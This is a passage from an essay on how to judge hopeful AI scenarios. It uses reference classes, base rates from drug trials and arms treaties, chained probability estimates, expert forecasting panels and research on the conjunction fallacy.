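People who dislike the result of an outside view usually say that the future will be different. Jewell and Cherp reply that the forces these people mention, such as falling costs and determined governments, also existed in the past, as did resistance to them. This reply is good for solar panels but weaker for AI, because no earlier technology could take over so much of the research that produces its successors.

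### Is society moving that way?

CLICCS, a climate and society research group in Hamburg, studies whether society is actually heading towards hopeful climate scenarios. Its *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2021* takes the scenario that the world reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and selects ten "social drivers" that could bring it about or prevent it, including UN negotiations, regulation, protests, lawsuits, company behaviour and what people buy.

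For each driver, a team reviews the evidence and answers the questions listed in CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2023* (2023). Would the driver support the scenario if it continued on its present course? Which conditions help or hinder it? Are there signs that it is changing direction, and what would make it change? The team then weighs the answers together and reaches a verdict in words.

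The Hamburg researchers have concluded in each assessment that net zero by 2050 is not plausible. *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2024* (Engels, Marotzke and colleagues, 2024) found that none of the ten drivers was strong enough to achieve it. Six supported some reduction in emissions, the media had mixed effects, and three worked against the goal: company behaviour, consumption, and investors' decisions about selling their fossil-fuel holdings. A year earlier the group had judged that investors' decisions supported the goal, so even careful judgements of a driver's direction can quickly become outdated. The method can also rule out bleak futures. In 2021 the group judged warming above about 4.9°C by 2100 not plausible, though scientists still dispute how seriously to take the highest-emission scenarios.

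The group sets a stricter standard for "plausible" than the word suggests. In 2021 it called a future plausible if it expected that future to happen "with appreciable probability". On the website for CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook*, "not plausible" means that people can't realistically expect a future to happen. Yet Engels and colleagues decline to estimate a probability, because the uncertainty about society is too deep. Since net zero by 2050 surely still deserves serious consideration, their verdict is best read only as a judgment that people shouldn't expect it.

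Their most useful warning, in the 2023 edition, is about the "social tipping point" that some climate writers hope for, after which society transforms itself quickly and permanently. The edition says that people who invoke one without explaining which social forces would set it off risk mistaking what they want for what is plausible. The AI version is a scenario in which an accident shocks the public and good laws follow within months. A reader can ask who is drafting those laws now, who is paying for the campaign for them, and whether support has grown or shrunk over the past year.

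### Decades of biology in ten years

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay about how much good AI could do. Its main prediction about medicine depends on "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and run in millions of copies. Once such AI exists, the essay predicts that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei thought it might come as early as 2026 or might take much longer. He hoped the results would include reliable treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, a fall of at least 95% in cancer deaths, and perhaps a doubling of human lifespan to about 150 years.

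This is a careful inside view. Amodei lists things that limit how much intelligence can speed up progress, such as experiments on living creatures, missing data and rules that protect patients. He argues that a small number of big discoveries drive most progress in biology, that talented people often make them without huge resources, and that enough AI researchers could make them at at least ten times the current rate.

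Mathematics shows how fast progress can be when results are easy to check. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was written so that a computer could check every step, and the community behind the checking software certified it the next day.

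Testing a drug takes years. BIO, an American industry group, reported in 2021 that drugs had taken an average of 10.5 years to get from their first human trial to approval over the previous decade, and that only about 8% of those that entered trials were approved. Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, is probably the best test of what AI changes. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule in about 18 months, and was testing the drug in people by early 2022. The company announced in September 2026 that the first patient had entered the final stage of trials. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The human trials would then have taken about eight years, so finding the molecule instantly would have saved well under a fifth of the total time.

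Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only a little, so researchers need many patients and a long time to tell whether they work, and that very good drugs get through faster. The leukaemia drug imatinib supports this. It won American approval in 2001, just under three years after the first patient took it in 1998. The first Covid vaccines took less than a year. But scientists had known about the abnormal chromosome behind that leukaemia since 1960, and the vaccine trials could finish quickly because so many people were catching the virus. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease can't finish that quickly, because researchers have to wait while healthy people grow older.

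At 10.5 years for each round of trials, researchers could complete about five to ten rounds in 50 to 100 years, each building on the results of the last. Amodei's prediction would require fitting those rounds into 5 to 10 years, or about one a year. At imatinib's pace, researchers could complete only three in a decade.

The calculation is unfair to Amodei in one respect, because progress doesn't always come in sequence. AI systems could develop thousands of treatments at the same time and also choose better ones. If 40% of drugs in trials succeeded instead of 8%, medicine would gain five times as many new drugs without shortening any trial. This helps most with diseases that researchers can tackle separately, and less with ageing, where each answer probably depends on the one before. Nobody can observe a 150-year life by 2036, so the most anyone could show by then is that some measure of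 ageing had slowed.

If powerful AI arrives around the end of 2026, Amodei's ten years end around the end of 2036. A drug that researchers first test in people in early 2028 would reach the market in 2038 at the usual pace and around the beginning of 2031 at imatinib's. In those ten years, AI could plausibly make decades' worth of biological discoveries, and some excellent treatments could reach patients. The 95% fall in cancer deaths by then is much less plausible, because nearly everything would have to move as fast as it has in the best cases.

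### How long governments take to agree

Many positive scenarios also depend on an international agreement, such as the deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040: Plan A*. A testable version of that assumption might be that the two countries sign a verified agreement to limit AI development within two years of opening talks.

The precedent closest in subject is discouraging. The Science Diplomat reported that, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding.

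This may not be the right comparison. The same great powers are involved, and in both cases inspectors would struggle to see what software does. But the Geneva conference works by consensus, so one country among more than a hundred can hold up the rest, while a deal between two countries needs only those two to agree. The great powers also weren't in a hurry. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The 13 years mainly show how long talks can last when important participants don't much want a result.

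Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better match for a deal between two rivals. The first limits on their long-range nuclear weapons took two and a half years to negotiate, from 1969 to 1972, and each side checked on the other by satellite. The treaty that abolished their medium-range missiles took six years, from 1981 to 1987, and included on-site inspections. The first treaty to cut their long-range arsenals took nine years, from 1982 to 1991. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, also included on-site inspections and took about a year, but the two countries had already spent 15 years inspecting each other's arsenals under the 1991 treaty. A list of signed treaties makes success look too common, because it leaves out the talks that failed. NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed cutting their troops in central Europe from 1973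 to 1989 and never reached an agreement.

Hopeful authors often say that a crisis would speed up international agreement, and some past cases support this. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In August 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention that obliges countries to warn one another about nuclear accidents.

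Both agreements were easier to reach than a verified limit on AI would be. Diplomats had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and the Americans and British had proposed a draft partial ban two months before the missile crisis. The partial ban left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The Chernobyl convention requires very little of governments until they have an accident.

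Other crises have produced much less. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 led the United States to propose international control of atomic energy the following year, but the plan failed. Covid killed millions of people, but governments didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, and they left an important part about sharing samples and vaccines for later. A crisis seems to help most when a draft agreement is ready and the obligations are easy to meet or check. A scenario that relies on a crisis should therefore include people writing the treaty and testing the inspection equipment beforehand.

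### Reporting more than one answer

The choice of past cases can decide the result. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate. A US–China AI deal is an arms agreement, a deal between rivals, a rule about software and possibly a response to an emergency. With ordinary events, we often have enough experience to tell which similarities matter. Nobody has that experience with AGI, so a hopeful author can pick the test ban while a gloomy one picks Geneva, and both can claim that history supports them.

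Even within a single case, the time taken can depend on the starting date. The test ban took nine months from the missile crisis and nearly five years from the opening of formal talks.

The honest course is to report the result under two or three classes, with the failures included. For the claim about a two-year deal, it might look like this:

| Reference class | How long it took | What happens to the two-year claim |
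|---|---|---|
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 13 years to start drafting, with two more for a text | Far too fast |
| Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow | 2.5, 6 and 9 years for three Cold War treaties, about one year for New START | Faster than the three Cold War treaties but slower than New START, which built on inspections that already worked |
| Agreements after a crisis | 5 months and 9 months, but over five years after Covid and no agreement after Hiroshima | The speed has precedents, but the quick agreements had no demanding inspections |

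Averaging the rows would be a mistake because the midpoint between nine months and 13 years, about seven years, fits neither a negotiation between two frightened governments nor a conference in no hurry. It is more useful to state the conditions that would make a fast agreement plausible: "Two years would be fast for a first agreement of this kind. It becomes plausible if both governments badly want one and if a draft and a way to verify it already exist." Readers can then argue about those conditions and watch for them.

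It helps to write down the reference classes before looking up how the cases turned out, and to let somebody who doubts the scenario choose one of them. Sometimes the choice won't matter. A reader who compares new reactors with past reactors, dams or motorways will conclude each time that the world's nuclear capacity isn't going to double by 2030. When every reasonable class leads to the same answer, an author who predicts otherwise needs an unusually good explanation of why the new case is different.

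## Estimate how probable the scenario is

Comparing a scenario with past cases shows which steps look hard, but not how likely they are to all succeed. Two careful people can study the same history of treaties and agree that a two-year AI deal between the United States and China is plausible, while one puts its chances at 5% and the other at 40%. They may never notice that they disagree unless somebody asks for a number.

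### Whether to give a number

Climate scientists have argued for a quarter of a century about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. It then used them to project between 1.4°C and 5.8°C of warming by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers couldn't do much with this range unless they knew how likely the top of it was. He argued that if specialists didn't estimate the probabilities, people who knew less would make up their own.

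Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. They feared that if experts made up probabilities, people would dismiss the real uncertainty.

The later history of a scenario called RCP8.5 mostly supports Schneider. Climate modellers published it in 2011 and named it after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it reaches by 2100. They described it as a kind of business-as-usual case but gave it no probability. Readers were left to judge its likelihood themselves, and many studies and news stories used it to show where the world was heading. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues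 answered that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%. Both papers can be right, since a scenario can fit fifteen years of data and still require an implausible amount of coal later. In 2021, ten years after RCP8.5 was published, the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

Granger Morgan and David Keith warned in 2008 that detailed storylines about energy made people overconfident. Psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that must be true whenever the detailed one is. Morgan and Keith wanted experts to give probabilities for ranges of emissions, because a single line on a graph has practically no chance of being exactly right.

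Shackle's objections to probability have partial answers. Supporters of subjective probability reply that a person's choices reveal how likely they think an event is, even if it can happen only once. Derbyshire points out that these personal probabilities must still add up to 1. That matters only when someone compares several rival scenarios. The estimate may still rest on very little evidence, which is a reason to give a range and explain it.

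*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and recommends treating AGI the same way. This works for bad scenarios, because being unprepared would do so much harm that it hardly matters whether the odds are 3% or 10%. It works less well for hopeful ones, because a government that relies on a good outcome may have skipped its other preparations, and so needs to know whether the odds are 10% or 80%.

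It is usually better to give a number, as long as the author also says exactly what outcome it refers to and by what date. A range with a reason is acceptable, such as "between 5% and 20%, mostly because I doubt the regulators."

### Measuring surprise instead

People who still don't want to use probabilities can rate outcomes by how much they would surprise them, which Shackle called potential surprise. Derbyshire explains that Shackle meant these ratings to help people decide between strategies. For each strategy, they imagine the possible gains and losses, then pick out the most arresting gain and loss. An outcome is arresting if it is large and wouldn't be very surprising. They then compare the strategies by these pairs, according to how much uncertainty they are willing to accept.

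Suppose a health ministry is considering halving the number of medical students because it expects a free AI doctor. The most striking possible gain is a large saving, but that depends on the AI doctor arriving on time, which would be mildly surprising. The most striking possible loss is a decade-long shortage of doctors because the AI doctor arrives late, which wouldn't be surprising at all. If the ministry keeps training as many doctors as it does now, the worst outcome it can easily imagine is paying for some it doesn't need. It can reasonably decide to do that without estimating any probabilities.

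The method is much worse at judging long stories. Under Shackle's rule for combining events, the surprise of A and B both happening is the greater of the surprise of A and the surprise of B once A has happened. A scenario made of mildly surprising steps is therefore only mildly surprising, whether it has five steps or fifty. By the same rule, nobody should be surprised when a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, because no single head is surprising. Potential surprise is a decent way to decide whether a scenario deserves attention, but judging how likely a chain of events is requires probabilities.

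### How the steps combine

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first happens, or P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). For a longer series, the product also includes the probability of each further event given that all the earlier ones happen.

A scenario can be unlikely even if every step in it is more likely than not. The free AI doctor, for example, might require that AGI arrives by about 2030, alignment succeeds, regulators in nearly every country allow the service, somebody pays for the computing, and patients trust it enough to use it. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 70% each, it falls to 17%, and at 63% each, to 10%.

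Estimating each step's probability given the steps before it, rather than on its own, can change the answer a lot. For example, a verified deal to limit AI requires both governments to want it, finish the text, fund the inspectors, let them in and make their companies comply. Somebody who looks at each step today, when neither government is trying, might give each one 50%, and multiplying the five gives about 3%. But the last four steps are hard today mostly because the governments don't want a deal. If they did, each of the four might have a 95% chance, and the result would be 0.5 × 0.95⁴, or about 41%. The 95% may be too generous, given how long arms talks have taken, but most of the difference between 3% and 41% comes from counting the governments' unwillingness five times instead of once.

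An outcome is more probable when there are several ways to reach it. Suppose three routes each have a 10% chance of being the main way most people get good basic care by 2036: a free AI doctor, clinics where nurses work with AI, and a paid service that almost anyone can afford. Only one can be the main way, so the chance that one of them succeeds is 30%. If the routes could overlap and were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Adding the three chances would then give too high a total, because it would repeatedly count futures in which more than one route succeeded.

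### Two opposite mistakes

People often believe a scenario with many steps because each step sounds plausible, but a scenario with five steps, each 80% likely, fails about two times out of three. Writing down where it could fail can help readers avoid this mistake. At 80% a step, the scenario fails at the first step 20% of the time, at the second 16%, and at the remaining three about 13%, 10% and 8%. If the scenario's author can't describe any of those failures, the 80% figures are probably too high, or nobody has thought about them.

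The opposite mistake is to multiply many estimates that are each too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. At 50% for each stage, his chance of surviving all six was about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 2% chance do happen. But a candidate who gets through the first three stages has probably shown a strength that will help with the others, so the estimates for the later stages should have been much higher.

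The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's estimate to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A person commits it by splitting an event into many stages, hesitating to give any of them more than a moderate probability, forgetting that success at one stage changes the odds at the next, and leaving out other ways the event could happen. The resulting estimate depends largely on how many stages the person listed.

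The label can be an excuse to dismiss a low estimate, though. Multiplying is the correct way to combine the probabilities of steps that all have to happen, and some events do need ten things to go right. A critic who thinks the estimate is too low should be able to say which step has the wrong probability, or which route to the outcome was left out.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4%. They wrote the essay for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges' estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and set the cost at $25 an hour, so an AI system that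 outperformed every scientist but cost far more than that to run wouldn't count.

The last column of this table is a judgement about how each step looks in December 2026.

| Step, given the ones before it | Estimate in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Too low |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | Too low for intellectual work, still open for physical skills |
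| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Probably much too low for intellectual work |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | No strong reason to change it |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Higher if AGI needs less computing than they thought |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | Open, but governments have begun to act |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Open |
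| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | Open |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Open |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | Open |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they deny making the usual errors of ignoring alternative routes and ignoring how the steps depend on each other. They say their steps are generic enough to cover almost any path to AGI, and that they accounted for dependence by imagining a world already on its way to AGI. In that world, companies build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, which makes AGI more likely. But war and regulation also become more likely, because a country that sees a rival about to get AGI may attack, and frightened voters will want governments to step in.

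This is a better defence than most people who multiply chains could offer, and it shows that dependence doesn't always raise the answer. Its weakness is timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give war a 30% chance of derailing AGI before 2043. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 1.8% a year, and only about 13% over the first eight years. So if the technical steps succeed early, a war has fewer years to prevent the outcome. They could reply that the danger is concentrated in the last years before AGI, whenever those are. That would limit the correction, but pandemics and depressions aren't concentrated in those years.

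The technical estimates now look too low. AI systems can already do long software tasks and help prove famous theorems. The estimate for running costs matters most because it is the lowest. It starts from the human brain, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. They put an 80% chance on AGI needing between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. A language model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so one that uses a trillion parameters and writes 100 tokens a second does about 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Their figure for the brain is at least 500,000 times higher. Hard problems may need hundreds of copies working for hours, and such a system still can't do every job, but the brain looks like a poor guide to how much computation intellectual work needs.

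If a reader now raises the first three estimates to 90%, 80% and 60% and leaves the rest alone, the total rises from 0.4% to about 4.5%. Even if all three were certain, the total would be only about 10%, because the obstacles in robotics, manufacturing and politics would remain. The claim of "less than 1%" therefore no longer looks defensible, but the paper's broader point, that a world full of brilliant AI could still fall short of its definition, holds up fairly well.

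Their worry about regulation also looks reasonable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the American government issued a directive on 12 June 2026 that suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This shows a government acting quickly once alarmed, though it isn't a delay until 2043.

### The exact story or something like it

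Most positive scenarios don't need everything on that list. The free AI doctor doesn't need robots, and a doctor's time costs well over $25 an hour in rich countries. Before estimating a probability, a reader has to decide how much of the scenario must come true.

A detailed scenario almost never comes true exactly as written. Suppose one includes twenty incidental details, such as which company moves first and who wins an election, and each independently has a 90% chance of coming true. All twenty would come true only about 12% of the time, even if everything important in the story were certain. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that being concrete in *AI 2027* meant "depicting one of many possible futures".

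A scenario's essential features are its critical assumptions and the outcome that follows from them. For the AI doctor, the essential features might be that by the late 2030s nearly anyone with a phone can get excellent medical advice from an AI system for free. It doesn't matter if this happens in 2036 or 2038, or if the first patient is a fisherman in Mombasa.

A good outcome of any kind is more probable still, because it includes every other route. With the earlier numbers, the free AI doctor has a 10% chance, and some good system of basic care has a 30% chance. The exact story, with those twenty details, has about a 1% chance. Three forecasters who gave these three numbers might seem to disagree, but they could hold the same beliefs.

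According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. For example, Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to turn into agents and 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant. Although the exact story was false, it would have helped someone in 2021 plan for better AI, but not plan an election campaign.

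Readers usually need the probability of the scenario's essential features, and which features are essential depends on the decision they face. The health ministry mainly wants to know whether AI will do most of a doctor's work by the time this year's students qualify. Whether patients pay for the AI hardly matters to that decision, so the ministry's estimate should include some futures that the scenario's author would call disappointing. Someone wondering how hopeful to be about AI in general needs the probability of any good outcome, and shouldn't lose hope because one route to it looks unlikely.

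If the scenario recommends an action, a reader also needs to know how much that action would help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that decision-makers can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would change it. A plan that raises the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30% may be well worth trying, even though the good outcome would still be unlikely, while a plan isn't worth much if the good outcome has a 60% chance with or without it.

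### What forecasting panels say about named scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) and members of the public. Many of its questions use named scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at most intellectual and physical tasks. A "moderate" scenario lies between them.

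In the panel's most quoted result, the average expert expected that at the end of 2030, 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality and 28% would choose the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally reported these figures as the average expert's chances of each scenario. A critic pointed out the error in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), and the institute changed its wording. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version.

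The share of panellists expected to choose a scenario can differ from the probability that it comes true. Suppose one forecaster is sure that progress will fall halfway between moderate and rapid, and that panellists will therefore split evenly between the two. Another thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will choose rapid and a 50% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 50% for rapid, but only the second forecaster's answer is close to a probability that the rapid scenario comes true. Because panellists must choose the best match, "slow" also includes futures slower than the one described, and "rapid" includes faster ones.

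In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how probable slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress and 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. AI seems to be roughly there already, four years early, so 38.6% now looks too high, at least for software. But the scenarios also cover robots, creative work and scientific research, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

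Even a reliable probability for rapid AI progress wouldn't settle how that progress would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. Economists who assumed the rapid scenario still forecast growth of only about 3.5% a year by 2050. An author whose positive scenario needs 15% growth therefore can't use the probability of rapid AI progress as the probability of the whole scenario.

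*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the latest forecasts for AGI itself, from a survey in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives AGI a 25% chance of coming by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these by the 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though group medians don't multiply exactly. These chances are far above 0.4% by 2043, but the panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour.

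### Good and bad outcomes of the same scenario

A rapid scenario describes what AI can do and not what happens to people, so it isn't in itself a positive one. LEAP's experts answered questions about both in two mid-2026 surveys. The figures on catastrophe come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and those on health from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's people die within five years.

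| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (about 2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 (79 years in 2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

Rapid progress makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely. The experts also estimated about a 25% chance that it would turn two more of the biggest economies authoritarian by 2040. They expected average global life satisfaction to barely change, however fast AI improved. An author who defines a good outcome as longer lives will therefore get a higher probability from their forecasts than one who defines it as happier lives.

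The panel's numbers are useful for checking particular claims. Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expects a lifespan of 95 years in 2100, far below the 150 years that Amodei hopes for. Amodei could still be right, but anyone who includes the 150 years in a scenario should treat it as a bold extra assumption, not a consequence of fast AI.

Readers can also check whether such numbers are consistent. When asked without reference to any scenario, the experts gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. Suppose the risk under moderate progress is 3%, halfway between the 1% for slow progress and the 5% for rapid progress. If we treat 28%, 49% and 23% as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, the overall risk is (0.28 × 1%) + (0.49 × 3%) + (0.23 × 5%), or about 2.9%. That is reasonably close to 2% for medians from separate questions. A result of 20% would have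 meant that some of the estimates needed revising.

Forecasts from a panel of AI models are less optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast of four leading models in September was 6%, three times the experts' figure, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. Nobody knows which panel is better at questions like this, because almost none of these questions have been settled.

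### How far to trust the panels

The experts' record on AI progress is mixed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That happened the following year, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. The experts evidently didn't expect it so soon, though their 60% forecast wasn't a mistake.

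Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests of AI research ability. Its respondents were largely early-career AI professionals who expected fast progress, so the two results may differ because different people made the forecasts.

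Political steps deserve more doubt than technical ones. Nardo argues that people who predicted well by extending technical trends have a worse record on politics and the economy, which will increasingly decide how AI turns out. This is an impression from a few cases, but it fits broader evidence. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. If one of the steps in a scenario is a treaty, it would be sensible to give the treaty a wide range, such as 10% to 50%, and see how much the scenario's overall probability changes.

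An average also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed or how few of them answered. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In a workshop that Metaculus and FLI (the Future of Life Institute) organised around four scenarios for 2030, on average only five or six people answered each question. The organisers warn readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

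A panel of forecasters would be most useful for judging a scenario if it were asked about each step separately. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried this with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. It asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers by 2027, and then how likely such a speed-up was to transform society. An author could ask similar questions about every critical assumption in a positive scenario.

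AI could greatly reduce the work this takes. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. These are hard to check because nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true. For example, if the United States and China never decide they want a deal, nobody will find out whether 95% was right for the four steps that would have followed.

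## Correct for biases in judging stories

Readers usually estimate a scenario's probability just after finishing it, when its details are still fresh. Psychologists have found that this tends to raise the estimate, even if the story contains no evidence. But other biases make hopeful stories seem less likely, so readers can't correct for bias just by trusting every scenario a little less.

### Detail makes a story seem likelier

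The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had students read a description of Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. About 85% of the students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

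The same paper, *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), also tested forecasts. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high as the first's. The gaps were smaller when the forecasters judged a fall in oil use and when 245 students judged a flood.

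| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations (forecasters) | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil use falls by 30% (forecasters) | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (students) | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

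Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so they had no contrast that would lead them to read the bare version as "suspension without an invasion". Their estimates are easier to defend if the longer version reminded them of a route they had overlooked, since anyone who learns of a new route to an outcome should think the outcome more likely. This may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Mentioning high prices also raised the estimate for a huge fall in oil use, even though a forecaster who imagines such a fall will think of high prices without any help.

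A causal link between the details matters most. In another of the experiments, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the heart attack to one man and the age to another, only 29% made the error. Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students thought a suspect was more likely to have killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than to have killed an employee at all. Tversky and Kahneman found that such additions tend to cause this error when they explain the event well, seem fairly likely themselves and wouldn't have come to mind at once.

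A good scenario writer looks for details that make a story more believable. "Rich countries pay for a free AI doctor for the whole world" sounds naive. "Rich countries pay for it after drug-resistant tuberculosis spreads from places with no doctors" sounds much better, though it can only be less probable because it also requires the tuberculosis to spread.

People can avoid this error. In 2010 the economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin reported that fewer people made it in the Linda problem than in the original study, and far fewer when they could win money for the right answer and discuss it with others. The error is also much rarer when people count cases instead of estimating probabilities. A reader can picture 100 futures in which AGI arrives by 2030 and ask how many of them have a worldwide free AI doctor by 2036, then how many of *those* also have the tuberculosis outbreak.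 It is hard to give a larger number for the second question.

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

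Another 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. But the effect didn't appear when they predicted the team's record for the season, so imagining an outcome doesn't influence every judgement about it. Students who also explained the imagined result were no more affected than those who only imagined it.

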